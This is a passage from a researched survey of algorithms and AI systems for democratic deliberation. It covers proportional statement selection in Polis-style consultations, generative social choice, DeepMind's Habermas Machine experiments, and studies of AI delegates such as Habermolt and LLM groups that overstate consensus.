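All these rules depend on who approves which statements, but most participants vote on only a small part of the list. Halpern and colleagues count 197 statements in Taiwan's consultation on Uber and an average of 10.57 votes per person, or about 5 per cent of the list. Moats and Tseng's totals imply about 27 votes per person, or 14 per cent.

The gaps do little harm to a popularity ranking, because a sample of votes on each statement is enough to estimate its support. Proportional selection also depends on whether the same people approve two statements, which is harder to estimate. Suppose the list has two places, half the participants approve only statement A, and the other half approve both B and C. All three have 50 per cent support. The list must include A, because choosing B and C would leave half the participants without a statement they approve. But if nobody has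 voted on more than one of the three, nobody can tell from the votes that A must be included. A program that picks two of the three at random will leave A out a third of the time.

A program that decides in advance which statements each person will see has to cover a huge number of combinations. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of people such a program needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements multiplies the people needed by at least about 2,000.

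Their solution is to choose what to show people as the votes come in. The program starts with any five statements and shows each new participant those five and some others. From the answers, it estimates how many points each of the others would add under proportional approval voting. It adds the one with the highest estimate, drops the statement whose removal would lose the fewest points, and repeats with new people. It stops when no other statement would add enough points.

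The resulting theorem guarantees that the final list meets the extended standard with a probability the convener chooses, such as 95 per cent, whatever opinions people hold. Each person must vote on more statements than the list has places. The theorem also gives an upper limit on how many people the method needs. For 197 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and a 95 per cent probability, the limit is about 4.3 billion people. If the convener accepts protection only for groups twice as large, it falls to about 12.6 million.

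Those numbers are for the worst case, and the method does far better on ordinary opinions. Halpern and colleagues tested it on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each of whom voted on 20 statements. To simulate people's answers, they first had to predict the missing votes, and the predictions may have been tidier than real votes. They also removed every statement that more than 60 per cent approved, because such statements make the standard trivial to meet. An improved version of the method, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising statements more often, passed a sufficient test for the extended standard in 83 per cent of cases. A simple ranking by approval passed in about 62 per cent, even though it had access to every vote.

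In a second test, Halpern and colleagues combined votes from two political forums on Reddit, r/politics and r/Conservative, and chose ten comments. When they ranked comments by approval, about a quarter of voters approved of at most one of the ten. Proportional selection with complete votes reduced this to less than a tenth. But the larger bloc lost some of its representation, and the share of voters who approved of seven or more of the ten fell from about 60 per cent to 40.

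A convener using the method would have to let the program control what participants see, and would have to set a deadline for new statements so that late ones could collect enough votes. Few conveners have tried anything like it. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) writes that almost all the work on representative lists has been academic.

### Letting a language model write the list

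All these methods choose from statements that participants wrote, but the statement that would suit a group best may be one nobody thought of. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a way around this in *Generative Social Choice*. They give the example of the Brexit referendum, in which voters could not choose an intermediate option even if more people would have supported it.

Their method asks a language model to do two things:

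- Predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, using what that person has written.
- Write a statement for a given group that makes the r-th highest rating in the group as high as possible. If r is the size of the whole group, the result is a lowest common denominator. If r is 1, the statement may please only one person.

With 100 people and five places, the program first requests the statement that would best satisfy 20 people. It assigns that statement to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest and sets those people aside. It then does the same for the remaining 80 and continues until everyone has a statement.

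If the model answers both questions perfectly, the list meets a standard called balanced justified representation. Each statement stands for an equal share of the people, and no group of 20 has a good reason to complain. A group has a good reason if its members would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or more, but all rate their assigned statements below 5. Suppose there were such a group, and consider the round in which the program first set aside one of its members. The whole group was still available at the start of that round, so there was a statement that 20 people would rate 5 or more. The program must have found that statement or one at least as good, so everybody it set aside in that round rated their statement 5 or more. That includes the group's own member, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rated their assigned statement below 5.

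The guarantee covers every statement the model could have written, as well as those that participants submitted. But a model can't read a whole nation's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can read only an eighth of the participants' opinions at a time, any such method would need an astronomical number of requests in some cases. They think these cases are contrived. If opinions have some structure, such as varying mostly along a few dimensions, a random sample of participants is enough, and its size does not depend on the size of the population.

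The researchers tried the method on opinions about chatbots and then, in August 2024, on abortion. For the abortion trial they recruited 100 US residents, balancing the sample by gender and 2020 vote. The participants described their views at length and rated how well each of five example statements captured their opinion, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). When the researchers hid one of these ratings and had GPT-4o predict it, the prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the model's predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

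The program then wrote five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people rated these statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

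The careful procedure explains only part of this impressive result. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o everything the first sample wrote and simply asked it for five statements. The same 100 people rated these too, and 78 put their matched statement in the top two categories. The arguments over abortion are so familiar that a language model could probably guess the main positions without a survey. A dispute over a town's bus routes would be a harder test and might show a bigger difference between the two methods.

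A convener also can't tell from the list alone whether the model has misjudged people or whether someone has hidden instructions for it in a survey answer. Fish and colleagues suggest checking the list with a vote on its statements and on ones that participants wrote. If the vote shows that 20 people out of 100 have a good reason to complain, the convener rejects the list. This way, the model only makes suggestions, which the participants can overrule.

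In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, two statements of equal length would satisfy ordinary justified representation but mislead the reader. Their standard gives the nine people nine-tenths of the words.

They also showed that if the model's predictions can be off by up to one point, a group entitled to a better statement may not get it, but at least one member would have gained no more than two points from it. They proved that no method can guarantee more. The average error in the abortion trial was close to one point, and the largest errors must have been bigger, so the guarantee is weak on a seven-point scale.

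Boehmer and colleagues tested the new version on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in an online consultation in Bowling Green. It scored better than four simpler methods, but the scores were GPT-4o's estimates of what the people who had written the comments would think, because the researchers couldn't ask them. They used one prompt to build the lists and another to judge them. The ratings from the two prompts had a fairly low correlation, so the better scores are weak evidence that residents would feel represented.

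### Comparing the methods

Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of choosing statements from the same set of opinions. They used American discussions on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis, about the right to protest, and focused on two questions that divided people. For each method, they counted how many participants approved none of the chosen statements.

When the list was very short, the methods built on justified representation left out the fewest people. Choosing the most popular statements did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, presumably because popular statements often share the same supporters. Bridging, which ranks statements by their support in the least favourable political group, usually came in between. As its design would suggest, it was the best at finding a statement acceptable to every group, but it requires information about people's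 politics.

No method was best on every measure. On somewhat longer lists, a program that selected only for variety sometimes left out fewer people than the proportional methods did. Hafid and colleagues also designed a rule that combines balanced representation with a check for near-duplicates, and it did especially well when choosing two or three statements. Most of the votes in the Remesh data were predictions, but the findings also held on a second dataset, from a British citizens' assembly, where all the votes were real.

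These comparisons use formulas to measure representation, whereas Venkat (2024) asked people whether they felt represented. His master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample that compared Polis's own summary with two alternatives. One used a proportional method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The other chose statements so that those within a single viewpoint did not contradict one another. Participants consistently felt that the proportional summary represented their concerns better than the Polis summary.

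Random assignment makes this the best evidence that proportional selection improves on what Polis offers now. It does not show that an official who reads the proportional summary makes better decisions. People may feel well represented because they recognise their own opinion in the list, even if it gives other opinions too much or too little room.

### One text or several

A convener can also ask for a single text that everyone might accept, which is what the Habermas Machine is designed to produce. Such a text is easier to act on than a list, but it can hide disagreement. If sixty people like it and forty barely tolerate it, a minister can't tell that from the wording alone. It may also be bland, like the statement in the Uber consultation that safety was the top priority. To avoid bland agreement, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, give more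 weight to the parts of a debate that people have written the most about.

Mathematical guarantees are also possible for a single text. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. Roughly, a group with 40 per cent of the people can block a text if its members all prefer the same 60 per cent or more of the possible alternatives to it. A majority therefore cannot impose a text that the minority ranks near the bottom, and a small group cannot block everything except its favourite. The paper's program samples possible texts and people's opinions of them to find a text that approximately survives all such vetoes.

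A proportional list shows disagreement without resolving it. The five statements on abortion show a legislature roughly how opinion divides, but no law could follow all five, so the legislature still has to vote or negotiate. The list can improve the negotiation because each side can see the other's position in words that side's own supporters accept, and how many people hold it.

The votes can help a convener choose between a single text and a list of statements. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores for how far voters agree, how varied their views are, and how far they divide into two opposing camps. If agreement is high, a single text leaves out little. If the voters form two camps, a single text is likely to be vague or one-sided, and a list describes their views more accurately.

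When a decision needs one text, the convener can publish a proportional list beside it so readers can see which opinions the text leaves out. Many courts similarly publish dissenting opinions with their judgments.

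## The Habermas Machine: AI that drafts a common position

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, drafts a single statement that everyone in a small group might accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Unlike Polis, which can only rank the statements its participants submit, the Habermas Machine writes new ones, lets the group choose among them and rewrites the winner after people have criticised it.

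The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, a language model that drafts statements meant to win agreement across a group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, including those whose answers trained the system. Participants give their views to the machine privately and never talk to one another. This saves time and stops loud people from dominating, but it is the main reason critics deny that the process is deliberation.

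### From five opinions to one statement

In a typical session, a group of about five people spent an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through six steps.

1. Everyone had five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model used all the opinions to write 16 possible group statements.
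3. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the 16, and the program held an election with those predicted rankings. It repeated this process to produce several winners.
4. The participants ranked these winners themselves, and a real election picked one.
5. Everyone wrote a private critique of that statement. The first model used the critiques to write new versions, which went through the same two kinds of election.
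6. The participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

In one of the experiments, people chose among four statements at a time, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the experiment's data.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. The second model can predict a person's preferences from a paragraph of their opinion, without their voting history, because it has learned what people who write similar opinions tend to prefer.

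The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that the simulated election did the most to produce statements people endorsed. Much of the system's success therefore comes from writing many drafts and discarding those that somebody in the group would probably dislike.

### An election among three statements

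Suppose Asha, Bill and Chloe have written about the voting age, and the first model has drafted three statements.

- P: Sixteen-year-olds should vote in all elections.
- Q: Sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections first, after lessons at school.
- R: The voting age should stay at 18.

The second model gives each statement a score for each person and turns the scores into rankings.

| | P | Q | R | Predicted ranking |
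|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | P, Q, R |
| Bill | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | R, Q, P |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Q, R, P |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Schulze method, which the German Pirate Party also used, compares the statements in pairs. Bill and Chloe prefer Q to P, and Asha and Chloe prefer Q to R. Q beats each of the other statements by two to one, so it wins.

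The method also works well with near-duplicates, which are common when one model writes all 16 drafts. Suppose three people in a group of five favour the compromise and two favour R, which keeps the age at 18. If the model writes three slightly different versions of the compromise, each supporter might rank a different one first. R would then win a count of first choices, with two votes against one for each version. In paired comparisons, every version still beats R by three to two.

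The researchers had the election use only the order of each person's preferences, partly because adding up scores would reward people for exaggerating their feelings. The drawback is that Q wins whether Bill can live with it or hates it. The group prefers the winning statement to the others on offer, but that doesn't make it a consensus. The researchers therefore also asked all participants how strongly they endorsed each statement, and used the answers to test for consensus.

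### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six. In each group, one member chosen at random became the mediator, received some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's by 56 per cent to 44.

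The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to like longer statements. When the researchers adjusted for length, they still found stronger endorsement for the machine's statements. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

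The machine did modestly better than beginner mediators. The experiment didn't include a professional mediator, who would normally question people before drafting anything. It also left out the critique stage, so it compared only first drafts. The machine's advantage in speed is much clearer, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Critiques made the statements better. In the three main trials, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put more work into it. The researchers therefore had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some of which the machine had written without using the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

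### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, participants said how much they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides. A split of three to two scores 20 points, four to one scores 60 and five to zero scores 100.

In the main trials, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person in a group of five switching from the minority to the majority raises agreement by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first trial, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

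To test whether people would have moved closer just by seeing what the others thought, the researchers had a control group of 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. Their agreement did not change. The paper's summary describes these people as having "directly exchanged views", which overstates the test because they could not ask questions or answer arguments. The result shows that reading other people's opinions is not enough to reduce division, but it doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation.

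The control group also wrote no critiques, which might explain part of the difference. But the trial with human mediators had no critique stage either, and when a human mediator's statement won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. A good group statement may therefore bring opinions closer together no matter who writes it.

Participants took the second survey right after the session, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. They reported no change of view in about 60 per cent of discussions and a move towards the group in 30 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph did. Some may have changed their minds a little, and others may have found the machine's version better written.

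### How much weight minorities received

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether the statements leaned towards the majority. They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between a text such as "No, I disagree. We should not raise taxes" and its opposite, and found where every opinion and group statement fell along it. They then looked for the mixture of opinions that best matched the group statement's position. In simplified form:

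position of the statement = w × (minority's average position) + (1 − w) × (majority's average position)

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight, w, was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the minorities objected. On a scale where the majority stands at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement falls at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28.

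This is encouraging, but the measure is rough. A statement that avoids the question will also fall between the two sides, and where a statement falls doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons.

The participants themselves tended to move towards the majority, even though the revised text gave the minority more than its share. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of cases and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. If people had changed sides at random, minorities would have grown more often than majorities, because majorities have more members to lose. So something other than chance drew people to the majority. The number of majority-leaning statements a group saw did not predict this movement, so repetition is an unlikely cause. Good arguments or a wish to fit in could explain it.

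### The trial with a representative sample

Most participants came from a website where people do online tasks for money. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, which helps to organise citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Only these 200 were a representative sample, although Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes all 5,734 participants as one.

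The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. They endorsed the AI's statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and their groups again became less divided. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

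| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

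The researchers found no significant link between how far the machine's statements leaned to one side and how much people's views moved. Such a link would have suggested that the machine pushed its own politics. The shifts also do not all favour one side of politics. But every group used the machine, so this trial cannot separate its effect from that of thinking about a question for fifteen minutes.

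Unlike an ordinary citizens' assembly, this one did not hear from experts. The machine doesn't check facts, so if all five people in a group believe the same false figure, their statement may repeat it.

### From five people to a thousand

The researchers think the system holds the most promise for much larger groups. Newer language models can take in a thousand opinions at once, but the researchers warn that a statement written to please so many people could be bland. It would also be hard to check whether the model had invented some of the opinions. At 65 words each, a thousand opinions would total 65,000 words and take about four and a half hours to read. Someone who read them all would still have to judge whether one paragraph summarized them fairly, and careful readers might disagree.

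In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues therefore propose working in layers. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine writes one statement for each table, then combines the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally combines the ten results into one. Anyone can read the intermediate statements to see where a point appeared or disappeared. Checking one table's statement means reading ten opinions, which takes about three minutes. But residents would have to let others read their opinions, and privacy is one reason to have people write to a mediator.

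Each layer also makes it more likely that an unusual point will be lost. If such a point has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each merger, it has a 51 per cent chance of surviving all three. Layers can also distort the balance of opinion. If every merger simply followed the majority, 216 people could decide for 1,000 if they made up six of the people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes that extremely unlikely, and the machine gives minorities some weight, but the arrangement of the tables could still affect the result.

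The proposal does not specify who would rank and criticise the statements in the upper layers. If all 1,000 residents did, each would have more to read. If each table sent one person, the scheme would need representatives again. The researchers had tested groups of no more than five and say the layered version needs testing in real settings.

A large consultation also needs many willing participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Sharoff describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if it was run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. If it didn't, an AI-mediated consultation would under-represent the sceptics from the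 start.

### What AI summaries leave out

A system for thousands of people, whether it works in layers or all at once, depends on a model that can condense many opinions fairly. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank to test this. They gathered 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five language models summarised the opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

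The researchers then trained a small model to predict such ratings, so they could test 18 language models without paying people to read every summary. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. A correlation of 0.48 is too low to trust the score of a single summary, but averages over many summaries are more informative.

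All 18 models, none newer than 2025, scored between 0.55 and 0.62 out of 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then stopped improving. This somewhat supports working in batches, although the study didn't test layers.

For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. On the five-point scale that human raters used, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point. The researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions on all ten questions. There the average gap was 0.036, more than 30 times the gap between groups chosen at random.

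The bias is therefore small but consistent. Some gap may be fair, since a summary that gives each view space according to its support will include less about rare views. The study doesn't specify how large a fair gap would be.

When Zhu and colleagues checked two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. These results do not support the claim, also made in their introduction, that the summaries depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions.

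The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, whereas these summaries neglected them. The two studies used different measures and very different group sizes, so the contrast proves little. But the Habermas Machine's first drafts had given minorities no extra weight, and the revised statements came after a round of critiques. Any government that uses AI to summarise public comments could let people respond to the draft summary before officials read it.

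### Is endorsement the right target?

The Habermas Machine looks for the statement people will like best, and several critics object to that goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises two of them. Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, and that a system that optimises for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by communicating with others. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of a target, training data and a way to combine opinions each reflect a view of what deliberation is for, so engineers settle a political question before anyone writes an opinion.

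Revel and Pénigaud make the related objection that participants reflect on their own but do not persuade one another, whereas in Habermas's theory people change their views by giving each other reasons. They write that "a mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation".

Suppose Bill opposes votes at 16 because he believes nobody that age pays tax. Asha, who is 17 and has a job, knows he is wrong and would tell him so in a conversation. With the Habermas Machine, she can correct the claim only if it appears in the group statement. A draft written to please both of them will probably leave it out. Asha then won't find out why Bill disagrees with her, and Bill will keep his mistaken belief even if they both endorse the compromise on local elections.

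The system's designers have answered the general objection, though without naming these critics. They say that common ground can mean points people accept for the sake of a discussion, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement might record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give a later meeting its agenda. People may also endorse a text because they think the process was fair. The designers accept that writing to a machine builds less trust and empathy than meeting in person, but point out that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. In surveys, most participants said they had learned about other views, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

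This is a good defence of the statements as a starting point for discussion, but a less convincing defence of the training target. The experiments trained the system on what people ranked highly, so a text that sets out a disagreement clearly can win only if people rank it above one that smooths the disagreement over. The designers could change the target, for example by rewarding drafts that name the main dispute, but that would be the kind of choice Palomo Hernández wants people to notice.

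Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it and challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The program would test whether an opinion influenced a clause by removing that opinion and rewriting the clause. The proposal is still a design. Language models often word things differently each time, so the program would have to repeat the test to tell a real influence from chance. But tracing would help people check a statement that condenses a thousand opinions, and it would let Asha see that Bill's claim about tax was missing.

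Real decisions would also give people a reason to manipulate the result. In the experiments, nothing depended on the statements, but a property developer in a planning consultation might write a more extreme opinion than he holds to pull the compromise his way. Tessler and colleagues say the system relies on participants being sincere and that researchers need to study how people could exploit it. They do not intend its statements to become binding policy by themselves, and Revel and Pénigaud likewise think such results should guide a public without binding it.

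## AI delegates that deliberate for citizens

Even with an AI mediator, people have to find the time to take part. An AI delegate is a language model that takes part for one person, arguing or voting based on what it has learned about that person's views. People who lack the time to follow every issue could have a say on all of them, as long as the delegate gets their views right and somebody notices when it doesn't.

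### A senator for every citizen

In a 2018 TED talk, the Chilean physicist César Hidalgo argued that direct democracy fails because people lack attention, not ways to communicate. He noted that during one two-year US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. He proposed giving everyone a software representative that would read every bill and vote on it, so that a country could have as many senators as citizens. People would train their representatives with data such as their reading habits or psychological tests. They could then let the software vote on autopilot or approve each vote themselves.

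Hidalgo called the idea augmented democracy. In an FAQ also titled *Augmented Democracy*, he recommended only unofficial trials without binding votes and admitted the technology was not ready. To stop one company from controlling the system, users would keep their own data and choose among competing prediction programs. As evidence that giving people a vote does not ensure wide participation, he cited Chile's Senador Virtual website, which had let citizens vote on Senate bills for more than a decade but drew only a few thousand votes per bill.

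### Predicting one person's vote

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

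The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left will always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives will always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the bundle rule can't make a prediction.

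These were predictions about types of people, since two participants with the same details would get the same predictions even if they disagreed. The models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for everyone else. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind.

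The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75 per cent. But a model can estimate a group's opinion well without accurately predicting any one member's views. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem with personality questionnaires, where models often kept their average error low by predicting scores close to the typical one.

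Newer models make fewer mistakes on easier questions, but they are still less accurate for some groups than others. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how nearly 11,000 Americans voted in three presidential elections from each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Both models predicted about 85 per cent of the 2020 votes correctly. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was off by only 3.1 percentage points on the overall Democratic share, but its estimate was 10.6 points too low among men and 10.8 points too low among people with no education beyond high school.

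A model with high accuracy can still produce errors this large if its mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose 1,000 men are split evenly between the parties and the model gets 150 of them wrong. If it misclassifies 75 men from each party, the totals stay the same. If it counts 128 Democrats as Republicans and 22 Republicans as Democrats, its estimate of the Democratic share is 10.6 points too low, although it is still right 85 per cent of the time.

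Qi and colleagues found no easy remedy. Asking Claude five times didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99 per cent of voters. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the sample included only 89 of them. The results became fairer when the profiles omitted gender but less fair when they omitted race.

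### Habermolt

A delegate that has talked to its user should know far more about them than one given only a short profile. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys tested this with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, became one of its most active users.

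On the site that *Habermolt* describes, an agent first interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns as a text called its memory. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. Users can also pick a deliberation themselves and answer questions about that topic first.

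Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement of common ground, and each ranks all the proposed statements for its user. The agents do not converse with one another. The program picks the winner with the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. When a new statement arrives, it puts the statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update them, and then works out the winner again.

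Users can inspect and edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements, and every edit leads to a new count. A weekly email shows them one thing their agent did, chosen by a language model as the most likely to misrepresent them.

Agents wrote more distinctive opinions for people after an interview on the topic. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that the texts are practically the same. Opinions written from memory scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory began "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people willing to do one may have more unusual views. Still, it suggests that when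 an agent's memory contains little about a topic, the agent writes what its model would usually write. The agents were instructed to admit when they had no clear evidence of their user's position.

Few users corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Some of them softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. The overstatement may come from the designers' instructions, which banned words such as "however" and told agents not to present both sides. Correcting an agent's memory affects what it writes in future but doesn't change its past opinions, so the most active agents leave the most mistakes uncorrected.

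In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using opinions from ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method came closest to the agents' views, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily an official could act on the result. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents less well. Low and Duys liken their method to a popularity contest, which rewards bland statements that nobody minds.

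### Agents that agree too easily

Even accurate delegates could distort a decision once they start to influence one another. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) therefore consider a digital representative faithful if the group reaches the same decision it would have reached with the person there. The representative doesn't have to copy the person's style, but small errors matter if they grow during the discussion.

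In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions with AI agents and compared the results. The groups had discussed a logic puzzle about cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". For this rule, the right answer is the vowels and the odd numbers. Each agent stood in for one person and started from the answer that person had given before the discussion. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, in an ordinary chat mode and in a mode that reasons before it answers.

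| Groups that reached full agreement | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| 98 groups, counting only answers people submitted | 52.0% | 86.0% | 95.9% |

The first row exaggerates the difference, because about a fifth of the people never wrote anything and were scored on their old answers. The other two rows are fairer, and both show a gap of about 34 percentage points for chat mode and 44 for reasoning mode. Shao chose these comparisons after seeing the results, but the comparison planned in advance, which used all 100 groups, found a difference in the same direction.

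The agents' agreement did not show that they were right. With the original cards, 84 per cent of the reasoning groups agreed on the correct answer. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Almost all the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Much of this agreement arose without discussion. On the original puzzle, 91 per cent of the reasoning groups agreed even when the agents could not see one another's messages, presumably because copies of one model solve a puzzle in the same way. Only 17 per cent of the reasoning agents kept their person's answer throughout. If all the delegates in an assembly ran on one model, unanimity could likewise reflect the model more than the citizens' views.

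A logic puzzle is very different from a political dispute, and agents can also err in the opposite direction. When Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) modelled agents on people who took part in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

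### Being represented and taking part

People seem fairly willing to let an agent speak for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide budgets among priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three ways of doing this and rated them out of 10. Joining a discussion with four AI agents scored 7.6, sending an agent to speak for them scored 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget scored 6.1. Participants considered sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves. None of the three methods involved discussion with other people, and participants were evenly divided when asked to compare such a discussion with sending an agent.

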